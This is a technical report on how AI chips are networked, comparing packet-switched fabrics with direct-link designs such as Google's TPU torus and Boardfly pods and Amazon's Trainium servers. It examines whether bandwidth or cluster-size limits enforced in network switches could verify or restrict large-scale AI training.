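# AI computing fabrics without packet switches, and whether limits placed in switches can survive them

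## How AI chips are joined, and the proposals to limit their connections

An AI computing fabric is the set of links and switches that joins a group of AI chips. AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. One chip is far too small to train a leading model, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which must exchange intermediate results every few seconds or faster. The fabric's speed strongly affects how many chips can usefully work on one model.

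If the connections between them are slow enough, even a hall full of powerful chips cannot train a large AI model in a reasonable time. These connections therefore interest people who want governments to be able to limit AI training, or to check that a rival is not doing it. Some proposals would put the limit in network equipment. In most data centres the obvious candidate is the packet switch, which receives data in packets, reads each packet's address and forwards it through the right port. However, some fabrics send much of their training traffic without using packet switches. Google's TPU pods and Amazon's Trainium2 servers join many chips by direct links, and Google adds optical switches that redirect light without reading the data in it. How much a limit in switches could achieve on such machines is an open question.

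### The parts of a cluster

A link is a cable, an optical fibre or a strip of copper on a circuit board, and it has a fixed maximum data rate. A port is the point on a device where a link attaches. A server usually holds several AI chips and an ordinary processor that manages them. Data going to another server normally leaves through a network card, which splits it into packets and adds an address to each.

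AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) divides the network of an AI data centre into three layers. The front-end network brings data to the machines. The scale-up interconnect has the fastest links and joins a group of chips, called a scale-up domain, so that they work almost as one computer. The scale-out network connects these domains across racks and buildings. It is slower and usually made of network cards and packet switches.

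Packet switches can also sit inside the scale-up domain. AMD's Helios rack holds 72 GPUs, and connecting every pair directly would take 2,556 cables, with 71 ending at each chip. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* explains that AMD instead connects the GPUs through six trays of switches, each with a capacity of 21.6 terabytes per second, so any chip can reach any other. Google and Amazon avoid the cabling problem by linking each chip to a few others and having the chips pass data along.

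### What a packet switch observes and does

Suppose a chip in one server has a block of numbers to send to a chip in another. The network card splits the block into packets of perhaps a few thousand bytes and gives each a header with the source and destination addresses. The switch receives a packet as a signal on one port, turns the signal back into bits, checks them for errors, reads the destination address and looks up which port leads there. If that port is busy, the packet waits in a small memory called the buffer. It typically leaves the switch around a microsecond after it arrived.

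As it forwards a packet, the switch handles several facts that a regulator might want: the packet's source and destination addresses, its length, the port it came in by and the time it arrived. Counters on each port add up the packets and bytes. The packet's contents also pass through the switch, but the owner can encrypt them, and the switch will still work as long as it can read the outer header. A switch can therefore reliably record which addresses exchange data, how much and when.

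An operator can also tell the switch to drop all packets between certain addresses, shut a port or hold traffic below a chosen rate. Rate limits commonly use an allowance that refills at a constant speed. Each packet uses up allowance in proportion to its length, and when none remains, the switch delays or discards further packets. A governed switch, meaning one that enforces a limit set by a regulator or a treaty, could rely on these ordinary functions. It would also need some protection against its owner, who has physical access to it and good reason to reconfigure it.

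*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Packets do carry the addresses of more distant machines, but the owner assigns those addresses and can reuse or translate them, so they are an unreliable way to count chips. A single switch can therefore apply a bandwidth cap (a limit on how fast data may pass between groups of chips) on its own, but it needs information from elsewhere to apply a size cap (a limit on how many chips may share fast links).

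### Why training needs fast links and serving needs fewer

In the most common arrangement for large-scale training, developers make several copies of a model and spread each copy over its own group of chips. Each copy processes different text and calculates gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. Before the next step, the groups must average their gradients through an all-reduce, a collective operation that leaves every participant with the combined result. There is one gradient per parameter, so hundreds of billions of numbers may have to cross between groups at every step.

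Unlike training, serving a model to users doesn't require groups of chips to exchange data with one another. Each group holds a full copy of the model and answers its own requests, taking in text and returning text. Chips within a group still exchange a great deal of data, so training and serving differ mainly in the data that crosses the group's boundary, and any limit has to apply there.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic between two servers with two GPUs each. It averaged about 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) during training and about 10 kilobytes per second (KB/s) during serving, a ratio of roughly 100,000 to 1. The test used far fewer GPUs than a production cluster, and the models were small, but the reason for the gap also applies at larger scales.

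### Three ways to limit the connections

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the fixed set in 2024. A manufacturer would assemble AI chips into a group called a pod and authorise each chip in advance to communicate at high speed only with the others in that pod. Communication with anything outside would be very slow, so an owner of many pods could not usefully combine them. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a tamper-resistant component certifies the connections, and chips disable themselves if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod. Repair complicates the scheme, because chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators must swap them, and a fixed set has to accept replacements while still rejecting unauthorised chips.

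O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser scheme, the adjustable cap. Every chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip connects to no more than a set number of others. A regulator or another trusted body could change that number for a particular owner. Chips would periodically look up the current number and cut connections if it had fallen. The cap could limit total bandwidth instead of the number of chips.

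As described, both schemes operate mostly in the chip, but O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether chips, switches or cluster-management software should enforce the limits. Management software already has detailed information about a cluster, but they doubt that it could enforce a limit securely against an owner willing to tamper with the software. Switches, as noted above, have only limited information about the cluster.

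The third proposal, in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), moves the idea of the fixed set into networking equipment, so that it could apply to chips already in use. A data centre would keep fast links inside each pod and run every outside connection through equipment with two speed settings, one very slow (for example, 1 megabit per second) and one normal (for example, 400 gigabits per second). Inspectors and security cameras would confirm which setting was on. Scher and Thiergart call the control a "physical switch", apparently in the sense of a light switch; the equipment around it might or might not be a packet switch. They would also consider enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter about as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of distributed training.

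The inspectors would learn nothing about the owner's code, data or models, which is a large part of the appeal. But they would need regular access to the building, and a government that left the treaty could restore full speed almost immediately.

### The worked example

Scher and Thiergart base their figures on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained largely in groups of 128 Nvidia H100 chips. They assume a pod of 128 chips and estimate how much data would have to cross its boundary. Their limit of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) equals 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s), since a byte is eight bits.

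| Traffic across the boundary of a 128-chip pod | How the figure arises | Rate in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 405 billion gradients of 2 bytes each, every 6.2 seconds | about 131 GB/s |
| Training adapted to slow links | a hundredth of the data, a hundredth as often | about 13.1 MB/s |
| Suggested limit | roughly a hundredth of the row above | 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) |
| Serving text | 40,000 tokens per second at 17 bits each | about 85 KB/s |

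Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Llama has about 128,000 of them, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. On these figures, ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving.

The second row matters more for setting a limit, because a government trying to cheat would use training methods developed for slow connections. In one family of methods, which includes DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains alone for a hundred steps or more before the copies compare results. Other methods compress the gradients, in one experiment by a factor of 117. Scher and Thiergart multiply a factor of 100 from each approach to get a combined reduction in communication by a factor of 10,000. They say this estimate is rough, because the compression result comes from fine-tuning, the adjustment of an already trained model, and the DiLoCo results they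 cite come from models far smaller than Llama. A limit of 1 Mb/s would make even training with these methods about a hundred times slower.

They also consider an owner who cheats by placing successive layers of one enormous model in successive pods. Only the intermediate results for each token would then pass between pods, and no gradients would need averaging between copies. At 125 KB/s, such a chain would process about 12.5 tokens per second. Even with another hundredfold improvement, it would be some 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

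With a limit of 1 Mb/s, loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow full speed now and then, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone would have to make sure that only a model went through at those times.

Newer evidence supports the principle of limiting bandwidth but suggests that the proposed limit is too low. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU group serving DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, might need about 1.4 MB/s, eleven times the suggested limit, because recent hardware produces far more tokens per chip. Image generation on their small test cluster peaked at about 700 KB/s, also well above the limit. They used a threshold of 1 MB/s instead, and it still caught a DiLoCo training run in which the two servers exchanged results only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes,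 but the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, well above the threshold. The monitor was ordinary software on the owner's machines, and they concede that the owner could easily fake its reports.

Training is also changing, which may be a harder problem. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, consists largely of running the model and involves comparatively little gradient exchange. Scher and Thiergart predicted something similar for training on text generated by other models. A limit designed to block gradients but allow tokens would still let developers run the model for this kind of training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test how much capability a developer could gain this way.

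The idea has nevertheless begun to spread. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets among the technical measures for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the start-up Lucid Computing, would limit each pod to the minimum hardware and outside bandwidth needed to serve a model of a given size. Its example is a single rack of 72 GPUs for a model with an estimated six trillion parameters.

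### How ready the proposals are, and whether any is law

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty governance mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Ansari gives networking restrictions built into the chip the lowest rating, speculative, meaning they are a concept without a clear route to a working product. Limits on cluster size in external infrastructure are rated near-term, meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. Scher and Thiergart had earlier rated their own scheme similarly, putting its feasibility at "High; <2 years".

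Ansari is more doubtful that such limits would stay useful for long, because training over slow links is improving, and notes that nobody has worked out which bandwidth would stop frontier training without hindering legitimate high-performance computing. That seems right for uses such as weather simulation, which neither the Llama calculation nor the 2026 prototype covers. The limits proposed so far also differ widely. Ansari reports an earlier idea, which grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to keep chips' bandwidth outside their pod below 1 GB/s. That is 8,000 times the Scher-Thiergart limit and, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, would leave ample room for training adapted to slow links.

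No government appears to enforce a cap of this kind today. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the bandwidth restriction central to the fixed set does not yet exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, once used the speed of a chip's connections to help decide which chips needed a licence, but it dropped that criterion in October 2023, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China and Macau sorts chips by processing performance and memory bandwidth, neither of which restricts how many chips a buyer may connect (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

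Other American measures have dealt with reporting and chip security. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 included reporting requirements for very large clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had only proposed rules to carry out the reporting, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Chip Security Act, a Senate bill described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, would require security mechanisms in exported chips, possibly including periodic location checks.

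Ansari's ratings suggest that a government wanting a cap soon should place it in equipment outside the chip, but a limit there can act only on data that passes through that equipment. In a rack like Helios, traffic between any two GPUs crosses a packet switch, but in a TPU pod or a Trainium2 server, much of it travels straight from chip to chip, where a limit placed in switches could not act on it.

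## How directly linked chips pass data without a packet switch

In a direct-link fabric, chips forward each other's data. The layout of the links determines how many hops the data takes and how much can cross the machine at once. These fabrics work very well for averaging gradients, but they are much slower than a switched network when every chip sends different data to every other chip.

### Rings, grids and fully connected groups

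The simplest layout is a ring, in which each chip links to its two neighbors. Two ports per chip are enough for a ring of any size, but data for the far side must travel through half of the ring. In a fully connected group, every pair of chips has its own link, so data crosses only one link to reach any other chip. The number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of chips, so designers fully connect only small groups.

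Grids fall in between. In a two-dimensional mesh, each chip links to the neighbours on its four sides, and a three-dimensional mesh adds the neighbours above and below. A torus uses the spare ports on the edge chips for links that wrap round to the opposite edge, which turns every row and column into a ring. In *TPU v4*, Google's account of one of its AI supercomputers, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) note that the wraparound links double the bandwidth both across the middle of the machine and for all-reduce.

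Suppose a torus has k dimensions with s chips along each, where s is even and at least 4, for a total of N = s^k chips.

- **Links: kN.** Each chip has 2k links, and each link joins two chips.
- **Longest path: ks/2 hops.** The farthest chip on a ring of s chips is s/2 hops away, and a packet may have to go that far in every dimension.
- **Links across the middle: 2N/s.** A cut through one dimension crosses N/s rings and severs each of them in two places.

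A 16×16×16 torus of 4,096 chips has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 links, a longest path of 3 × 8 = 24 hops, and 2 × 4,096/16 = 512 links across the middle. Its bisection bandwidth is 512 times the speed of one link. The table compares other ways to connect the same number of chips.

| Layout of 4,096 chips | Ports per chip | Links | Longest path (hops) | Links across the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2 |
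| 64×64 mesh | up to 4 | 8,064 | 126 | 64 |
| 64×64 torus | 4 | 8,192 | 64 | 128 |
| 16×16×16 mesh | up to 6 | 11,520 | 45 | 256 |
| 16×16×16 torus | 6 | 12,288 | 24 | 512 |
| 16×16×16 grid, every line fully connected | 45 | 92,160 | 3 | 16,384 |
| Fully connected | 4,095 | 8,386,560 | 1 | 4,194,304 |

Going from two dimensions to three takes 50% more links and quadruples the number that cross the middle of the torus. Even so, the bandwidth across the middle, called the bisection bandwidth, grows more slowly than the number of chips. Jouppi and colleagues give it as proportional to N^(1/2) in two dimensions and N^(2/3) in three, where N is the number of chips, so a three-dimensional torus with eight times as many chips has only four times the bisection bandwidth.

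The grid with fully connected lines is less common. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) calls it a 3D full-mesh and cites Huawei's UB-Mesh-Pod as a related design. The full-mesh keeps paths very short, but each chip must divide its bandwidth among many more links.

### The router on each chip

Chips in a torus can forward each other's data because each one contains a small router. Google has built one into every TPU since 2017. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes how the router works in the TPU v4.

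Suppose the chip at position (2, 3, 5) in a 16×16×16 torus has a packet for the chip at (14, 4, 7), where the numbers give the position along the X, Y and Z dimensions. Its router looks up the destination chip's number in a forwarding table, which lists the link to use. Here the table lists the backward X link, because going backwards from 2 to 14 takes four hops, through 1, 0 and 15 using the wraparound link, while going forwards would take twelve. The next chip's router does the same lookup and passes the packet on. Once the packet reaches X = 14, the tables send it one hop along Y and then two along Z. It arrives after seven hops, without using the processors on the six chips in between.

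Packets follow dimension-order routing, which means they finish one dimension before starting the next. Google's software writes one route for each pair of chips into the routing tables when a job starts and doesn't change it until the job ends. If the destination is exactly halfway round a ring, both directions are equally short. In a regular torus, packets then go forwards from even-numbered positions and backwards from odd-numbered ones, which spreads the load.

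Each router also has a small buffer, and a neighbour sends only when there is room. This can cause deadlock, where all the buffers around a ring are full, every chip waits for the next, and nothing moves. Dimension-order routing prevents these circular waits from forming across several dimensions. To break them within a single ring, the router keeps two separate queues for each link.

The on-chip router serves much the same function as a packet switch, but it is part of the AI chip, and the job's own software fills in its routing table. A regulator therefore has no separate box to replace with a governed one.

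Engineers can also build a large machine from chips with small forwarding tables. *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020) describes how Google engineers joined 4,096 TPU v3 chips in a 128×32 mesh, although each chip's table had room for only 1,024 entries. Each table listed only the chips in the same row and column, and the engineers still ran training benchmarks on the whole machine. This worked because gradients can be averaged along rows and columns, so no chip has to address the rest of the machine.

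### Averaging gradients around a ring

In a ring of four chips, A, B, C and D, each chip has computed its own gradients and needs the sum of all four sets. Each chip divides its gradients into four blocks.

In the first step, A sends its block 1 to B, B sends block 2 to C, C sends block 3 to D, and D sends block 4 to A. Each receiver adds the incoming numbers to its own version of that block. In the second step, B sends the combined block 1 to C, which adds its own version and sends the result to D in the third step. D then holds the complete sum of block 1, and each of the other chips holds the complete sum of one other block. In three more steps, the chips copy the finished blocks round the ring without adding to them.

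Each chip has sent six blocks, each a quarter of its gradients, or 1.5 times their full size. With N chips, there are N − 1 steps of adding and N − 1 steps of copying, and each chip sends 1/N of its gradients in each step. It therefore sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its gradients in total, which is 1.875 times for 16 chips and just under 2 times for 4,096. Adding chips barely increases the amount each one sends, and every transfer goes to an immediate neighbour.

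A single ring through 4,096 chips would need 8,190 steps, and the small delay at each step would add up. A 16×16×16 torus needs only 90 steps. The chips first add their data along X, which leaves each chip with a sixteenth of the data, summed across its row. They then add that sixteenth along Y, add each chip's remaining share along Z, and copy the results back in reverse order. Each chip still sends a total of 2(N − 1)/N times the data.

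If the chips do all the adding themselves, no method can send less data than ring all-reduce. *INC-MoE* (2026) tested the two halves of ring all-reduce, started together, on four machines with 100-gigabit-per-second connections and reached 97.5% of the theoretical maximum speed. *Short-circuiting Rings for Low-Latency AllReduce* (2025) reports that when the physical network is itself a ring, the ring method can be the best choice for messages of every size, including the small ones for which engineers often prefer other methods.

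Packet switches that can add numbers as they forward them have some speed advantage over a torus. In the same *INC-MoE* test, such switches would raise the theoretical maximum from 133 to 200 gigabits per second. An emulated version was 26% to 32% faster than the ring.

Dividing bandwidth among the dimensions of a torus can slow training more. Developers often give each form of parallelism its own dimension, for example by averaging gradients along X and exchanging parts of a layer along Y. During each operation, links in the other dimensions may be idle. *ACOS* (2026), which proposes fabrics made from many cheap optical switches, found a torus consistently slower in its training benchmarks because each collective operation could use only a third of the bandwidth. Developers can avoid some of this slowdown by splitting the gradients into parts and sending them along different dimensions at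 once, if the job's layout allows it.

McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reach a much less favourable result in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance*. They calculate that an all-reduce among 48 chips for a model with 462 billion parameters would take 4.83 seconds on a torus and 1.12 seconds on a switched network with equally fast links. But they assume that each step sends the whole set of gradients instead of dividing it into blocks, which they acknowledge can be faster but leave out for simplicity. With the 7.2 gigabytes of gradients they list and links of 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the ring method would take about 0.3 seconds on either network. Most of the gap they report therefore seems to come from the choice of method.

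The proposed bandwidth limits are meant to restrict gradient-averaging traffic, which needs packet switches less than any other traffic on a torus.

### When every chip has data for every other

In an all-to-all, each chip has a different block of data for every other chip. The chips in between cannot combine or reuse blocks, so each block has to be sent separately all the way to its destination.

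On a ring of 16 chips, the average distance to a destination is 4 hops. In a 16×16×16 torus it is three times that, about 12, so every gigabyte a chip sends uses about 12 gigabytes of link capacity. With six outgoing links that each carry data at a rate b, a chip can send at only 6b/12, or b/2. An ideal switched fabric with the same six ports would let each chip send at 6b, twelve times as fast.

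The bisection gives the same answer. Each chip sends at rate r, and half of its data goes to chips on the other side of the machine, so the 2,048 chips on one side send 2,048 × r/2 = 1,024r across the middle. The 512 links there can carry 512b in that direction, so r cannot exceed b/2.

For a three-dimensional torus with s chips along each side, the penalty is 3s/4, which is 3 for 64 chips, 6 for 512 and 12 for 4,096. Faster links speed up the torus, but they do not change this ratio if the switched fabric uses them too.

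Comparing the two designs at equal port counts favors the switched fabric, which would need many more cables and switches. McClure and colleagues point out that a common three-tier switched network with one port per chip has 3N links, as many as a three-dimensional torus. At 4,096 chips, each chip could send at b on that network and at b/2 on the torus. The torus is therefore two times slower when the networks have the same number of links, compared with twelve times slower when they have the same number of ports.

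When the sides of a torus are unequal, designers can recover part of the loss by shifting the wraparound links so that they return to a different row. This arrangement, called a twisted torus, shortens the longest routes. Jouppi and colleagues measured all-to-all rates 1.63 times as high on a twisted 4×4×8 torus as on a regular one, and 1.31 times as high on a 4×8×8 torus. *RailX* (2025) notes that this kind of twist can at most double the bisection bandwidth.

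### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer

All-to-all traffic matters because many leading language models now use a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary (dense) model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its large layers with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a selector chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses eight per token. The design lets developers make a model much larger without a matching increase in computation.

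The experts sit on different chips, so at each of these layers the fabric has to carry every token's data to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then bring the results back. This takes two all-to-all exchanges. The next token may need different experts, so developers cannot simply place the chips that communicate most next to each other. Choi and colleagues cite a 96-GPU system serving such a model in which communication took up to 59% of the running time.

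McClure and colleagues calculate that when DeepSeek-V3 is trained with 64 chips sharing the experts along one dimension of a torus, an all-to-all takes 282 milliseconds, compared with 35 on a switched network with links of the same speed. On a ring of 64 chips, the average path is 16 hops and each chip has two links, so each chip can send at an eighth of the speed of one link. This calculation does not depend on how the gradients are divided. Arranging the 64 chips in a square cuts the all-to-all time to 184 milliseconds but triples the time for passing results between successive stages of the model, from 26 to 78 milliseconds.

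### How large the difference is in practice

Measurements on a real torus roughly follow the theory. A TPU v4 chip has six links of 50 GB/s each, or 300 GB/s in total. In a 4×4×4 torus, the formula predicts an all-to-all rate of 100 GB/s per chip, about a third of the total. Zu and colleagues measured 75.9 GB/s. On a twisted torus of 256 chips, the rate was 54.3 GB/s, less than a fifth of the links' combined speed.

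Comparisons with switched fabrics mostly rely on calculation or simulation. Choi and colleagues built a model of serving costs and checked it against Nvidia H100 clusters, with errors below 10%. They had access only to switched clusters, so their figures for the torus are extrapolations. They estimate that, with the same total bandwidth per chip, the data transfer in an all-to-all takes about three times as long on a 64-chip torus as on a switched network, and about six times as long on a 256-chip torus.

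Serving software can hide much of this delay by splitting a batch of requests in two and computing on one half while the data for the other half is travelling. When users could wait 40 milliseconds or more per token, the torus came close to the switched network in total output. At 15 milliseconds, the batches were too small for this method to help, and the switched network stayed ahead. However, the fabrics without switches delivered 20.6% to 56.2% more output per unit of equipment cost. An operator with the space and power for extra machines might reasonably choose the slower network.

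Training may be even less sensitive to how chips are linked, at least in small groups. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulated grids of up to 36 chips with total bandwidth held constant. Fully connecting the chips made serving a mixture-of-experts model up to 3.9 times as fast as on a mesh, but it did not speed up training. Serving involves many small messages, for which the number of hops matters, while training sends large ones that depend mainly on bandwidth. Paths are short in a grid of 36 chips, so this result doesn't rule out a large penalty for training across thousands.

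The speed of the switched network matters as well. Jouppi and colleagues simulated a TPU v4 machine in which InfiniBand, a common switched network, joined groups of eight chips through links half as fast as Google's own. All-reduce took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as on the torus, and all-to-all 1.2 to 2.4 times as long. Since chips spend only part of their time communicating, overall training might have slowed by as little as 10%.

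Switched networks have improved since then. For recent hardware, McClure and colleagues take a link in a GPU network to be twice as fast as a link between TPUs. At those speeds, by their formulas, the torus is faster for all-to-all only in groups of fewer than about 50 chips. It is still faster at every size for all-gather, in which every chip receives a copy of every other chip's data, because each chip can receive on six links at once.

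Google and Amazon have both changed their designs in response to mixture-of-experts models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that Google kept the torus for its new training chip but gave its serving chip a different layout, called Boardfly, which also links chips without packet switches. With 1,024 chips, the longest path is seven hops in Boardfly, compared with 16 in an 8×8×16 torus. Google says this reduces delays by up to 50% in communication-heavy work.

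Amazon put packet switches in two of its four types of Trainium3 rack. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, expect those two types to hold most of the Trainium3 chips and attribute the change to mixture-of-experts models. They explain that a torus runs short of bandwidth for these models as messages grow from 16 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, which happens when a server handles more requests at once. For dense models, they expect the switches to add little speed and raise the total cost. The popularity of mixture-of-experts models could therefore send more traffic back through switches that could enforce limits, but a developer who wanted to avoid such switches could still train a dense model on a torus at little disadvantage.

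### What a failed chip or link does

When a chip fails in a switched network, the other chips can still reach each other by their usual routes. In a torus, the failed chip's router stops too, which removes up to six links and breaks a ring in each dimension.

A single broken link does less harm because traffic between the two chips it joined can take three hops through another dimension instead of one, although it must share those links with other data. Google's forwarding tables stay fixed during a job, so the software has to load the detours before the job begins. A packet can get past the break by first taking one hop in a different dimension and then following the normal order. Zu and colleagues measured a drop in all-to-all throughput from 75.9 to 70.0 GB/s, or about 8%, on a 64-chip torus with one wraparound connection out of service.

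McClure and colleagues calculate that when one link breaks, a torus performs better than a switched network during all-reduce, because only one ring slows down. The switched network performs better during all-gather and all-to-all, because it can spread the displaced traffic over many spare paths.

Training can also continue around a failed chip. *Highly Available Data Parallel ML training on Mesh Networks* (2020) describes a method that routes gradient averaging around a hole in a two-dimensional mesh. In tests on 512 and 1,024 TPU v3 chips, training lost little speed. The paper's alternatives are to repair the machine quickly or run the job on a smaller, undamaged part of the mesh.

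Finding a large enough undamaged part is the harder problem. All the chips in a training job normally have to work at the same time, so one failure interrupts the whole job. In a switched network, an operator can replace a failed chip with a spare almost anywhere in the building. In a plain torus, a spare elsewhere is of little use because its cables lead to the wrong neighbours. Scattering a job across the machine also moves its chips farther apart. McClure and colleagues find that placing chips randomly in a three-dimensional torus triples the average distance between those that need to communicate, compared with placing them along one dimension.

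The chance that all the host computers a job needs are available falls quickly as the job grows. If a job needs 1,024 hosts and each is independently available 99.9% of the time, all of them will be available at once only about 36% of the time. At 99% each, the figure is about 0.003%. Zu and colleagues saw a similar drop in Google's TPU v3 pods, which had fixed cabling. The chance of finding a usable set of chips fell steeply as jobs approached 1,024 chips. Smaller jobs reduced it further by leaving gaps between the chips they used, so the scheduling software sometimes had to move those jobs to clear a continuous block.

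Google's later pods use optical switches to connect a healthy block of 64 chips in place of a faulty one. A single failure can still affect many working chips. *Morphlux* (2025) observes that when one TPU fails in a job that spans several racks, Google moves the job off that chip's entire rack.

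## Direct-link machines in service: Google's TPU pods and Amazon's Trainium servers

Google and Amazon both run large AI models on directly linked chips, but Google's linked groups are much larger. Its largest pod joins 9,600 chips without a packet switch between them. Amazon's Trainium2 servers link at most 64 chips, and most of its newer Trainium3 servers have packet switches inside. Both companies use ordinary packet switches to connect one group to the next, so the size of a group determines how much traffic would bypass a limit placed in those switches.

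### From 256 chips to 9,600

Google's TPU v2 (2017) and TPU v3 (2018) used a two-dimensional torus, with up to 256 chips per pod for v2 and 1,024 for v3. TPU v4 added a third dimension and raised the maximum to 4,096. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) describes the seventh generation, which joins 9,216 chips in what Google calls a superpod. In April 2026, Gupta and Mugazambi presented the TPU 8t training chip, which increases the superpod to 9,600 chips.

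The links have become faster too. Google gives Ironwood's total link bandwidth as 1.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) per chip. Its 48 link lanes each run at 112 gigabits per second (Gb/s), so the chip can send at most 672 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and Google's total must count both directions. Each of the six links therefore carries about 100 GB/s each way, twice as much as the TPU v4's. Gupta and Mugazambi say that the TPU 8t doubles the bandwidth again, which implies about 200 GB/s each way per link.

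| Pod | Chips | Layout | Each link, one way | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 3D torus | 50 GB/s | 24 hops |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 3D torus | about 100 GB/s | at least 32 hops |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 3D torus | about 200 GB/s | at least 32 hops |

The path lengths for the two newer pods assume the most compact torus possible. For Ironwood that is 16×24×24, which gives 8 + 12 + 12 = 32 hops.

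Google's headline figures for computing power are harder to compare because they use different number formats. An Ironwood superpod has a peak rate of 42.5 exaflops (42.5 billion billion operations per second) with 8-bit numbers (FP8). ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives 121 exaflops for a TPU 8t superpod, nearly three times as much, but with 4-bit numbers (FP4). According to Gupta and Mugazambi, the 4-bit format doubles the speed of the chip's matrix unit, so the newer superpod should reach about 60 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, roughly 1.4 times Ironwood's rate.

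### The wiring of an Ironwood superpod

An Ironwood rack holds 64 chips, four to a tray, wired as a 4×4×4 cube. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) lists 64 connections along circuit boards, 80 through copper cables, and 96 through optical fibres that leave from the six faces of the cube. The 144 board and copper connections are all the links between chips inside the rack, and the 96 fibres provide one outside link for each of the 16 chips on each face.

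A superpod has 144 such racks, with 9,216 board links, 11,520 copper links and 6,912 optical links, or 27,648 in total. The board and copper links, three-quarters of the total, stay within a rack. Each optical link is counted once but joins two racks, passing through Google's optical circuit switches, and none of the links passes through a packet switch.

Each rack does contain a packet switch, the top-of-rack switch, which connects the rack's machines to the data centre's network. Makhija says the direct links handle computation within a superpod. Network cards handle computation that spans several superpods, and traffic to and from storage. A regulator who replaced every packet switch around an Ironwood superpod with a governed one could therefore measure the training data coming in and the gradients passing between superpods, but not the gradients that the superpod's 9,216 chips exchange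 with one another.

The chip itself has some of the parts that might be needed to enforce a limit. The on-chip router is in the same package as a root of trust, a protected circuit that can check the chip's software at start-up. Google added the root of trust for customers who want their data kept confidential, and nothing in Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy suggests that it restricts which chips may communicate.

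### Shorter paths without packet switches

The Boardfly layout of Google's serving chip, the TPU 8i, has three levels:

- **Board.** Four chips share a board, which has 16 links to the outside.
- **Group.** Eight boards form a group of 32 chips. Each board uses 11 of its outside links to reach the other seven boards over copper cables, so some pairs of boards have two links between them.
- **Pod.** Each board has five links left, which gives the group 40. It needs 35 of them to link directly to each of the other 35 groups, through optical circuit switches.

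The full pod therefore has 36 × 32 = 1,152 chips. Google says up to 1,024 are active, which leaves 128, or four groups, presumably as spares.

Data for a chip in another group first goes to the board in its own group that has a link to the destination group, then crosses to that group, and then goes to the destination board. This route uses three links between boards and up to one hop within each of the four boards it visits, for a maximum of seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus of 1,024 chips. The count of seven is easiest to explain if every pair of chips on a board has its own link, as Google's diagram of Boardfly indicates. However, Gupta and Mugazambi also describe the four chips as a ring, in which opposite chips are two hops apart, and they do not reconcile the two descriptions.

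Boardfly resembles Dragonfly, a layout that supercomputer builders normally make from packet switches. Google gets much the same benefit from the routers on its own chips. Some switches also add numbers as they forward them. The TPU 8i does this addition in a dedicated engine next to its network links, so the data doesn't have to travel to the main processor and back. Google says this cuts on-chip delay by a factor of five.

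All this makes it less likely that Google will need packet switches inside its pods to run mixture-of-experts models. Google recommends the TPU 8i both for answering users and for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. A developer could do much of the post-training inside one pod.

### Trainium2 and its 64-chip limit

Amazon's first training chip, Trainium1, came out in 2022 and used a 4×4 torus. Trainium2 kept that layout within each server. *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a server with 16 chips in a two-dimensional torus and an UltraServer that joins four of these servers. Each chip in an UltraServer is also linked in a ring with the chips in the same position in the other three servers, which makes a 4×4×4 torus.

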